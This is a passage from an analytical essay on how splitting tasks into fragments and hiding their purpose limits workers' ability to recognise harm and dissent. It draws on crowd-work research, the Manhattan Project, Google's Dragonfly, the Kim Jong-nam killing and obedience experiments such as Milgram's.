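A worker learns far more from the second half of the pieces than from the first. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar describe a similar effect in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, when workers piece together a requester's private information. A postcode, a gender or a date of birth reveals little on its own, but the three together identify 87% of people in the United States. The researchers were worried about dishonest workers, but an honest worker who wants to know what a requester is doing has to combine fragments in the same way.

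The 57% depends on the signs being independent. Twelve crops from one photograph of a desert should count as little more than one sign, because they all show the same desert. Six signs that are 1.5 times as likely in a harmless project as in a harmful one would cancel six of the suspicious ones, so a long run of innocent tasks from the same requester should lower a worker's suspicion. A piece that is equally common in harmful and harmless projects has a ratio of one, so a worker could see thousands of them without learning anything about whether the project is harmful.

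Two workers can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same piece. If one has read worrying things about the requester and starts out thinking a harmful purpose is 10% likely, the sign that raised the other worker's estimate to 9% raises hers to 53%. What a worker already knows also affects what she can recognize in an image. Fatma had left Aleppo at 17, and when Miceli asked whether the satellite images might show Syria, she said the architecture and vehicles looked familiar. A colleague from elsewhere might not have recognized them. Neither Fatma nor Miceli could be certain, and confirming that the images showed Syria wouldn't have established what the labels were for.

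Workers can easily lose knowledge like Fatma's when designers make the pieces smaller. They probably need to see enough at once to recognise their own country's buildings from above, just as they do to translate.

### Scattering the pieces

The worker in the last row of the table reached a 57% probability of harm because she saw all twelve pieces. If a platform instead assigns the pieces at random among 100 workers, there is about a 50% chance that nobody gets more than one. The chance that anyone gets three or more is only about 2%, and a worker who gets two would put the probability of harm at just 2.2%. Almost no worker who gets a piece therefore has much reason to be suspicious, even though the twelve pieces together make harm more likely than not.

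On Mechanical Turk, workers choose tasks from a list, so someone who keeps returning to one requester can gather more evidence than random assignment would give. A platform that assigns the tasks can prevent this. *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks* (Celis, Reddy and colleagues, 2016) gives rules for dividing jobs such as transcribing audio or digitising forms so that no worker learns too much of the private information in them. When the requester decides who gets which piece, the method leaks nothing by the paper's measure. A compromise version gives workers some choice, and its leak doesn't grow with the number of tasks, even if workers collude. These rules protect people such as patients whose details appear on a form, but a requester who treated the project's purpose as the private information could presumably use similar rules to hide it.

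Assigning pieces at random would matter less if the workers could discuss them. Twelve people who each held one piece and trusted one another's reports could multiply their likelihood ratios and arrive at a 57% probability that the purpose is harmful. Under a ban on discussion, each would stay at 1.5%. Dzieza told NPR Illinois (2023) that companies instruct annotators not to talk about their jobs, even with fellow workers, to try to prevent leaks about how the companies train their AI.

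Many crowd workers seem to be isolated even without a ban. For *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers in 2015 to add themselves to a map and link to other workers they communicated with. Of the 10,354 who took part, 1,389 (13.4%) had a link to anyone, and half of those had no more than two. The true share was probably higher, because workers who talked but didn't exchange nicknames for the study would not appear as linked. On the map, 994 of the linked workers formed a single connected group, so a suspicion that started there could have spread to many others.

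Talking to one another doesn't help workers much when their pieces contain little evidence of the purpose. Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen while living in a refugee camp in Kenya. He told reporters, in an article published by the Pulitzer Center, that he and his friends used to ask one another what the work was about. One two-minute clip might feature someone in a market, and the next someone saying that the city's security was poor. They never worked it out. Appen had US military contracts that involved Somali speech, but the reporters couldn't establish whether Ismail's recordings were connected to those contracts.

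### What gives a purpose away

Images can reveal a lot, depending on how much of the scene the requester leaves in. *CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) tested how small a part of an image workers could recognise. Everyone who saw a fifth of a face recognised it as a face, and 40% recognised one from a tenth. Other workers saw all or part of a face, then tried to pick out the same person from a line-up of six. About 60% succeeded after seeing the whole face, but only 13% did after seeing one of three segments, which is no better than guessing.

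Over a range of sizes, people knew what kind of thing they were looking at but not which one. The experiment was about faces, and only 15 people saw the three large segments, but the same may be true of purposes. A crop small enough to hide a protester's identity may still show that there was a protest.

One visual clue can change what workers do. Lasecki and colleagues posted a task that sent Mechanical Turk workers to a second task, which appeared to belong to someone else, and asked them to bring back the details from a picture of a credit card. When the card was an obvious fake with the name "Card Holder", 62.1% did so, compared with 32.8% when it looked real. The instructions were the same in both cases, so the picture caused the difference, but the experiment couldn't establish the workers' reasons.

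Place names and worked examples can also reveal a task's purpose, especially when a familiar requester changes what it asks workers to find. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls marking wildlife in satellite images for a requester that sometimes named the location, such as the Galápagos. Kauffman became suspicious when the requester asked for "border crossings" and its examples showed footpaths in an unnamed desert.

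Detailed instructions alone are not enough for a worker to infer the purpose. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes a Bulgarian team that labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. The client had supplied example pictures and a step-by-step guide, but the team didn't know where the photographs came from or exactly what the dataset was for. Such a guide explains how to apply a label, but it reveals the purpose only if few other projects would use that label, and many harmless businesses might want to identify damaged cars.

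A client's name can be stronger evidence than anything in the task. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) explains that the Toloka tasks looked fairly innocuous, and that reporters made the connection to surveillance because the platform happened to show which company had commissioned each one. Workers could often see the names too, but Santosh, a worker in India who had done tasks for NTechLab, was concerned to learn that his work might have contributed to political surveillance. The name was strong evidence to a reporter who knew that NTechLab supplied Moscow's camera network, but almost none to a worker who had never heard of the company and hadn't looked it up.

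Requesters sometimes have to reveal part of the purpose to get good work. When Kaur and colleagues asked workers to cover up private information in images and gave examples of what to hide, the workers covered more than half of the image in five of six runs. The workers did best when they were also told what the image was needed for, such as finding somebody's library card. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a survey by Huang and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers thought that knowing a labelling task's purpose would help them when the task was confusing.

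This somewhat limits secrecy, but only for tasks where the right answer depends on how someone will use it. Whether a man in a video is running or riding a bike doesn't depend on who is asking, so the requester can get accurate labels without saying who they are for.

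## What did compartmentalization do to dissent in secret projects?

Governments hid the purpose of work from the people doing it long before some crowd-work requesters did. Compartmentalization means giving each member of an organisation only the information their job requires. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Most of its workers didn't know what they were making, but some did, which allows a rough comparison of how the two groups objected.

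Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". His rule was that people should learn everything their own work required and nothing more. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army carried this out. The Army put employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody could learn much from the part they held. Suppliers weren't allowed to make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms to hide what the materials were for.

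### What workers at Oak Ridge could tell

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced uranium for the bomb. Mary Anne Bufard worked in a laundry there. She held each clean uniform up to an instrument and sent it back to be washed if the instrument clicked. She was screening for radiation, but she only learned that after the Army had used the bomb. Bill Ragan spent three years watching a dial climb from zero to 100 and then turning a valve.

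Officials at the electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium using huge magnets, went further and gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product. A worker who believes a false explanation will use it to interpret every later clue, and may end up further from the truth than someone who knows only that the work is secret.

People noticed odd things. Railway wagons arrived full and left empty. George Turner, who managed workers at Oak Ridge, remembered a man who quit because he had watched two smokestacks for two months and never seen any smoke. The stacks were drawing fresh air in. According to one rumour, Eleanor Roosevelt was building a model socialist community there. So workers had enough clues to become suspicious, but these suspicions had nothing to do with a bomb.

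They were also free to go, and they went in large numbers. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak workforce of 125,310 and estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The difference is mostly turnover. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth left in an average month, and three resigned for every one the managers dismissed. The recorded reasons for resigning were:

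| Reason | Share of resignations |
|---|---|
| Own illness | 26% |
| Moving elsewhere | 19% |
| Another job | 14% |
| Working conditions | 13% |
| Illness in the family | 13% |
| Living conditions | 7% |
| Joining the military | 6% |
| Wages | 2% |

The recorded reasons for leaving add up to 100%, and none of them is an objection to the bomb. A wartime personnel office might not have written down such an objection, but most of these workers couldn't have had one because they didn't know there was a bomb. Workers can quit on grounds of conscience only if they know what their work is for.

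Sources disagree about how many people did know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, only project officials and top scientists were fully aware of the project. Gest was a young chemist at Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he calls it "ridiculous mythology" that only a few senior people knew what was going on, but he accepts that the ordinary plant workers were mystified.

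### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British team in January 1944. He worked on the bomb only because he feared that Germany would build one first. Some forty years later, he recalled in *Rotblat Account* that Groves had remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

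Rotblat could not have learned from his own work that the project's purpose had changed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he describes measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, and those measurements would have been the same whoever the bomb was meant for. He learned of the change from the people around him. He was living with James Chadwick, who led the British team and had Groves to dinner, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr used to come to his room in the morning for the BBC news and stay to talk about a future arms race. If officials had told Rotblat the purpose only when he arrived, the information would have been out of date within a year.

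Others also learned very little from his departure. When he asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that conversations in it were invented, and the chief admitted that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so colleagues who might have been considering leaving for the same reason as him never heard that someone had done so.

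In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. There may have been others, since whoever was able to hide Rotblat's reason for leaving could have hidden theirs too. Most of the scientists stayed. Rotblat gathered from conversations before and after he left that many wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people at least had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

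### The petitions of July 1945

Leo Szilard helped start the atomic bomb project in 1939, when he drafted a letter urging President Roosevelt to develop atomic power and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard, now chief physicist at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, was trying to stop the Army from using the bomb on Japanese cities. In a cover letter dated 4 July, he told colleagues at other sites that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and that scientists on the project would have much less excuse for silence. His argument applied only to people who knew what they were helping to do, which excluded the project's laundry workers.

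Szilard's first version, which asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, got 59 signatures in Chicago. He softened it to win more support. Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. Between 67 and 70 people in Chicago signed this version; counts vary. At Clinton Laboratories, at least 67 people signed a different text, which recommended that the United States describe and demonstrate the weapon to Japan before using it without restriction. Gest, who was one of them, found another 18 names in the National Archives on a petition dated 13 July. He puts the total number of signers at about 152.

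Secrecy limited the number of people who signed Leo Szilard's petition. Few people at any site knew enough to consider signing (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Nobody could ask a colleague to object to the bomb without revealing that there was one. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller meant to collect signatures, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director, talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

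Szilard submitted the petitions through official channels on 19 July. They went from the physicist Arthur Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, then to Groves, and reached the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 1 August. An assistant put them in the secret file. According to a later memorandum, the proper authorities had already settled the question, and sending the petitions to the White House would have served no useful purpose. Truman never saw them, and the Hiroshima bomb fell on 6 August.

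Officials also changed the scientists' message when passing it to their superiors. In a poll of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 72% wanted some demonstration of the bomb and a new chance for Japan to surrender before its full use. When Nichols forwarded the petitions, he told Groves that the papers generally supported the existing plans. He later explained that 61% of the scientists had favoured using the bomb "in a military setting". He got that figure by adding the 15% who wanted whatever use was most effective to the 46% who wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another offer of surrender.

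After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition. An officer wrote back, in a letter stamped "Secret", that Groves presumably wanted it kept secret because readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government didn't release it until 1958. Two undated lists in the archives sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date each one's job ended. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' job titles alongside Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The lists don't prove that, but few of the signers kept working on weapons, some because they couldn't get a security clearance and others because they still objected.

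### What the comparison can support

All the known objectors came from the small group who knew about the bomb. That fits the idea that people need to know a purpose before they can object to it, but this group differed from the other workers in much more than knowledge. The signers were mostly scientists, with years of education, valuable skills and an association at Oak Ridge where they already discussed the future of atomic energy. Some could reach senior officials, as Szilard had when he argued his case in person to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. A laundry worker who learned about the bomb would have had none of these advantages, and might have been glad that it could end the war.

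Rank alone doesn't explain the signatures. Going by the job titles on Dannen's list, 22 of the 70 Chicago signers were junior physicists, junior chemists, research assistants, a technician, or a "computer" (then a person who did calculations). They had little influence, but they worked in the same laboratory as Szilard and knew what he knew. Their education still set them apart from most of the workforce.

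A better comparison is between the same people at different times. When Rotblat objected in 1944 and Szilard in 1945, each had the same education and much the same standing as when he joined. Both had known about the bomb throughout, and they worked on it willingly while they believed it was a defence against Germany. They objected after the purpose changed, so knowing what they were building had not been enough to make them dissent.

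In August 1945, almost every Manhattan Project worker learned at once that they had been helping to build an atomic bomb. More than 10,000 people left around September, including many plant operators at Oak Ridge, but it is hard to tell whether any left because of what they had learned. The war had ended within days of the announcement, which gave people ordinary reasons to go home, and the bombs had already been dropped.

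Even people who knew the purpose usually didn't object. Nobody has a good count of those who knew. If there were 2,000, the petitioners were about 8% of them, and if there were 10,000, about 1.5%. Many never had a chance to sign, particularly at Los Alamos. Even so, the Chicago poll suggests that a majority of scientists could want the bomb used differently and still keep building it. Signing a petition was also a much smaller step than leaving. The project can't show whether people object less when their own part is small, since no one varied that while holding the rest constant. The obedience experiments are the place to look for an answer.

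### The case for Groves's rule

Groves had real spies to worry about. By early 1943 Soviet agents were getting information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley, and by April 1944 one had obtained a good deal from Chicago. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed on a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Investigators handled about 100 suspected espionage cases and more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Groves's rule limited what a corrupted person could give away, since people can't betray what they don't know, whereas Christiano wanted narrow views to keep people from being corrupted at all.

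It is less clear how well compartmentalization worked. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security forces did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. The rule was also loosest there, because Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could discuss the whole problem. Groves could fairly have said that the worst leak came from the place that ignored his advice. But Fuchs, the source of that leak, was there to help design the bomb, so he would have learned a lot even if he had been told only what he needed for his job.

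Scientists usually complained that compartmentalization caused delay. Szilard told Congress that the project could have had bombs eighteen months earlier, but that putting two related facts in different compartments had kept people on the project from realising they could produce enough uranium-235. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, having decided that he would be more useful elsewhere. He compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, who had led an earlier report calling for a demonstration of the bomb, conceded after the war that the Army had needed to be strict about secrecy, but thought the "stiff price" had been wasted talent and time. Groves, however, believed the rule made people more efficient because they stuck to their own work.

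Szilard's estimate cannot be tested, but it suggests that people need the same freedom to talk whether they are putting together facts about how to build something or about what it is for. A manager who restricts one will therefore probably restrict the other.

Compartmentalization also applied to outsiders who might have objected on the public's behalf. In 1944, when the Manhattan Project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, officials briefed seven leaders of Congress and relied on them to keep the subject from the other members. In early 1945, Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of waste, pressed to inspect the sites. He agreed not to object to the funding in the House in return for a visit.

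### Dragonfly

Google's Dragonfly was a much smaller secret project, run in peacetime, and its workers could easily find other jobs. It was a search engine for China that would have hidden results about subjects such as human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. The Intercept (2018) reported that by the summer of 2018 only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees, about 0.35%, had been briefed on it.

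Groves was mainly hiding the bomb from enemies and rivals abroad, but Google's executives were hiding Dragonfly partly from their own staff. According to Mateer (2018), summarising The Intercept's investigation, they were so worried about internal opposition that they withheld major details from the security and legal teams and avoided taking notes at high-level meetings. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) adds that they threatened to fire employees who spoke out. They also shut out privacy staff, whose job was to raise objections. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on Dragonfly for several months, had warned about the danger to people who searched for banned information, but the head of the project didn't think this justified changing the plan.

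Most employees learned about Dragonfly from the press, when The Intercept published leaked documents in early August 2018. Within about two weeks a letter was circulating inside Google, organised partly by people who had protested against its military drone contract. The letter's central complaint was that "we do not have the information required to make ethically-informed decisions". The signers wanted an ethics review that included rank-and-file employees, an ombudsperson, published assessments of controversial projects, and enough openness for people to choose what they worked on. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Google employees protest secret work on censored search engine for China*, a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the number of signers as about 1,400, which is 1.6% of the workforce.

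The organisers saw that protest alone couldn't solve the problem. In an email quoted by Entrepreneur, they wrote that relying on employees to organise against each dubious project "assumes employees know about a project to begin with".

Dragonfly gives better evidence than the Manhattan Project of how compartmentalization affects dissent. The employees who signed the letter in August had the same education, rank and pay as in July, but now they knew about the project, and in July hardly any of them had known enough to object. The news also brought criticism from senators and human rights groups, however, which may have made it easier to speak up. And signing a letter that asks for openness is a weaker form of dissent than refusing to build a search engine. Among the few hundred who had been briefed, The Intercept found one person who left partly because of the project and one who refused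 to join it, though there may have been more.

It is also unclear whether the letter stopped the project. In December 2018 The Intercept reported that Dragonfly had "effectively ended" after a dispute over 265.com, a Chinese website that Google owned. Dragonfly engineers had been using search data from the site without telling the privacy team, which complained when it found out. If that account is right, the decisive objection came from a small group that had the authority to refuse, once it learned what the engineers were doing. TechSpot (2019) reported that employees then noticed about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February, but Google denied that work was continuing. On 16 July 2019 a Google vice president told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project.

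### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Đoàn Thị Hương from Vietnam, said they had thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show. They said the men who hired them had already paid them to play similar tricks on strangers.

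If they were telling the truth, they had learned from the earlier pranks to expect another harmless one. Their part was substantial and direct, since they touched the victim with their own hands. The planners relied more on hiding from them what the physical act would do than on dividing it up.

Criminal law calls someone used in this way an innocent agent. Such a person carries out the physical part of a crime without the guilty state of mind it requires, for example because someone has deceived them. The law then treats the deceiver as the one who committed the crime. In an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court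 held the mother guilty of murder.

No court decided whether Aisyah and Hương were innocent agents. Prosecutors charged both with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence in Malaysia, and pointed to security footage of the women hurrying to the washrooms after the attack. In August 2018 the judge found enough evidence of a planned conspiracy to require them to present a defence. In March 2019, before they could do so, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and the judge released her without acquitting her. Hương pleaded guilty in April to the lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means and was free by early May. Four North Korean suspects had flown out of Malaysia on the day of the killing and never stood trial.

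Even a clear ruling that the women were innocent would only have settled whom to punish. It would have come two years after the death, and the men it blamed were out of reach. The women had spent those two years in prison, facing execution for something that, by their account, they would never have agreed to do. Blaming the planner is fair to a deceived worker, but her chance to refuse mattered mainly because it came before the harm and because she might have warned somebody.

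If ignorance protects workers from blame, some may prefer not to ask what their work is for. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts in many common-law countries treat people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it much as if they knew it. This gives workers a reason to ask questions only if they already suspect something.

The nurse in *R v Michael* in a sense declined the task. She left the medicine on the mantelpiece because she thought it was unnecessary, much as the man at Oak Ridge quit because he thought the plant was doing nothing. If she had known what was in the bottle, she probably wouldn't have left it where a child could reach it.

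## Do people object less when they do only part of a harm they know about?

A worker who knows what a task is for may still carry on because her own part is small or because many other people are doing it too. Psychologists and economists have studied this using people who know, or think they know, that they are contributing to a harm. Their experiments therefore test the effects of distance from the harm and shared responsibility for it, rather than the effects of not knowing about it.

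The best-known experiments on this question are the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version with 40 men who had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met an experimenter and an accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, and the teacher tested him on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, the teacher was told to press the next of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and had labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock".

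The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a 45-volt sample and had no obvious reason to think the machine was fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer, and responded to any reluctance with up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts. Psychology students who read a description had predicted that about 1% would. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, so they evidently knew they might be hurting someone.

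### Reading the words while someone else gives the shocks

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, each with 20 or 40 people. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the results of each version against his handwritten data sheets. These are the versions most relevant to divided work. The "colleagues" in them were actors posing as fellow teachers.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
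|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, doesn't cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves after explaining the task | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two colleagues urge the teacher to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Two colleagues defy the experimenter | 4 of 40 (10%) |
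| Participant reads out the words, a colleague gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

The participants who only read out the words could tell what was happening to the learner and were helping to cause it, but just three of the 40 stopped. When participants pressed the switches themselves and heard the same cries, 15 of 40 stopped. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about two times in a thousand.

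When somebody else worked the switches, the participant also had a colleague who was willing to give the shocks and might have gone on without him. In the version in which two colleagues urged the teacher to obey, willing company raised obedience by 10 percentage points. The other 20 points of the increase might therefore come from not pressing the switch. With 40 people in each version, that split is only a guess.

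Obedience also fell as the learner came closer, from 62.5% when he was in the next room to 30% when the teacher had to hold his hand down. The face-matching worker is much further from the protester than any of these teachers were from the learner. But she is also far from the person giving the orders, and Milgram's participants were less obedient when the experimenter was further away. None of the 23 versions combined a supporting task with an experimenter outside the room, so we can't tell from them which kind of distance would matter more to her.

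In Australia, Kilham and Mann (1974) divided the job between a "transmitter", who passed on the order to give a shock, and an "executant", who pressed the switch. Transmitters obeyed more than executants. Blass (1999) reports in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* that 28% of the executants went to the maximum shock (40% of the 25 men and 16% of the 25 women), the lowest rate he found for a standard version of the experiment. So few may have obeyed because they took their orders from someone they believed was another volunteer. Comparing the two roles with each other is therefore safer than comparing the 28% with Milgram's 65%.

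A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Only giving orders* (2018), 35 people took turns giving painful shocks themselves and ordering someone else to give them, and each time they were free to choose whether to shock. On average they gave shocks themselves on 29.2 of 60 occasions and ordered them on 31.6, a difference of about four percentage points. But these people were in command, and someone doing a small part of a large task usually has a boss. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, 40 people relayed an experimenter's orders to the person who gave the shocks. They passed on 82% of the orders to shock, and only 12 of the 40 said they had ever disobeyed on purpose.

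### How far to trust the shock experiments

Milgram reported that nearly all of the men believed the shocks were real. On average, they rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.4 on a 14-point scale. But Haslam and colleagues later pointed out that many participants seem to have been sceptical, and that Milgram's notes suggest some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously. Someone who suspected that the learner was acting could go to 450 volts without being willing to hurt anybody.

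The experimenter also often went well beyond the four scripted prompts to keep people going, as work by Gina Perry and Stephen Gibson showed. Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, had already studied the Yale archives for a 2012 book. *The Less Shocking Reality of Milgram's Experiments* (Haslam and Perry, 2014) adds that the widely quoted obedience rate of 62.5% comes from a single version with 40 people. Across the 21 versions that could be combined, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to the maximum, so most people disobeyed.

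These criticisms weaken the 65% figure more than the comparisons between versions. If disbelief and extra pressure were about equally common in two versions, the difference between their results would still be informative. But nobody knows whether they were, and participants may have found a room with two more actors less convincing.

The 2014 synthesis can't settle this. Haslam and colleagues coded each version for 14 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Having only a supporting task multiplied the odds of going to the end by about nine. But only one version had this feature, so the estimate depends on the same 40 participants as before rather than on all 740 people in the synthesis.

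I would not rely on the size of the effect. Its direction is better supported, because Kilham and Mann's transmitters and the people in *Only giving orders* also did more harm when someone else pressed the switch.

A Polish experiment, reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), tested whether people resist more when they have done more of the job. Milgram's "teachers" only tested the learner and punished his mistakes, without teaching him anything. Grzyb and Dolinski had 40 people do the same, while another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching him the material. For ethical reasons the experiment stopped at 150 volts. Of those who only tested the learner, 90% pressed every switch, compared with 77.5% of those who had also taught him. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13), although the people who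 had taught him needed significantly more prompting. They had also got to know him, which may have mattered more than their larger share of the work.

### Why a smaller part might be easier to accept

Milgram eventually explained his results with what he called the agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. In a 1974 passage that Blass quotes, he wrote that such a person feels responsible to the authority but "feels no responsibility for the content of the actions". Someone who does the whole job alone can enter this state, but dividing the work would presumably make that easier.

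The evidence for the agentic state is mixed. After the experiment, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed fully assigned only slightly more of it to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's account, reply that people may judge themselves differently afterwards than they did during the experiment. Critics also point out that the politer prompts often worked, while the only outright order, "You have no other choice", always failed. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that this order contradicted a promise that participants could leave.

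*Working Toward the Experimenter* proposes instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and wanted the research to succeed. If so, telling workers a task's purpose would matter a great deal, but those who agreed with the purpose could work harder.

People may also have obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of different versions of Milgram's experiment. It found that, on average, 54.6% of participants went to the end if stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, but 11.3% did if they could stop without a clash. On Mechanical Turk, a worker could return a task without speaking to anyone, so Milgram's higher figures probably overstate how many informed crowd workers would carry on.

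The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed a mechanism that doesn't require an authority figure. People normally follow their moral standards because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways they avoid that self-condemnation while doing harm. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) lists several, such as giving the harm a nicer name, playing down its effects, and blaming the victims. People can also minimise their own role by shifting responsibility to whoever gave the order or spreading it among everyone involved.

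Bandura thought that dividing labour helps people spread responsibility, because each piece looks harmless alone and workers start to focus on doing their piece well rather than on its purpose. A worker who has read that the police want to identify protesters may, an hour later, be thinking only about whether two noses match, though she would still describe the purpose correctly if asked.

This suggests different remedies from those Milgram's account suggests. If workers carry on because they have handed responsibility to a boss, weakening the boss's authority over them should help. Continually reminding workers how their piece connects to the harm should help if they have stopped making that connection. Neither remedy would have much effect on a worker who sees the connection, accepts that she is partly responsible, and has concluded that refusing would make no difference.

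### "Someone else will do it anyway"

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested that last line of reasoning in an experiment with real consequences. Students in Bonn watched a video of mice dying in gas, then chose between ten euros and the life of a healthy young mouse. They didn't know that a laboratory had bred the mice at stake, found it couldn't use them, and would otherwise have gassed them all.

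In one version, 124 students each decided alone whether to take ten euros and let one mouse die. In the other, 128 students decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. Of the students deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04). At least one member took it in each of the 16 groups, so all the groups' mice died.

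Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let the ten euros be worth 1 to a student, let c be how bad the deaths of the mice seem to her on the same scale, and let p be the chance that all seven others refuse the money. Only then is her choice decisive. Her two options are worth:

Taking the money: 1 − c

Refusing it: −(1 − p)c

If a student in a group refuses the money, the mice still die unless everyone else refuses too. Let p be the chance she gives to everyone else refusing, and c be how much the deaths bother her, in units of the ten euros she is offered. She does better by taking the money whenever c is at most 1/p. A student deciding alone has p = 1, so she will refuse if the death bothers her more than losing ten euros would. A student in a group who thinks p is 10% will refuse only if the deaths bother her more than losing a hundred euros would.

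Consistent with this model, the less likely the students thought they were to be decisive, the more often they took the money. There is evidence that they didn't make up low estimates to excuse themselves. When the researchers repeated the experiment with donations to a children's cancer charity in place of mice, they also asked 87 outsiders to estimate the chance of being decisive, and paid them for accuracy. The outsiders' estimates were about the same as the participants'. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance, which was actually about 0.2%.

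Even among the students who were certain that they couldn't save the mice, 17.9% turned down the money.

In the charity version, each student could take ten euros or let the charity have fifteen. Of the students who decided alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight. The researchers then told the group members whether anyone had destroyed the donation and unexpectedly asked them to choose again. The share taking the money rose to 70.8%, while it barely changed among students deciding alone. In another version, group members chose one after another and could see what had happened so far. About 32% took the money while the donation was still intact, compared with 95% once somebody had destroyed it.

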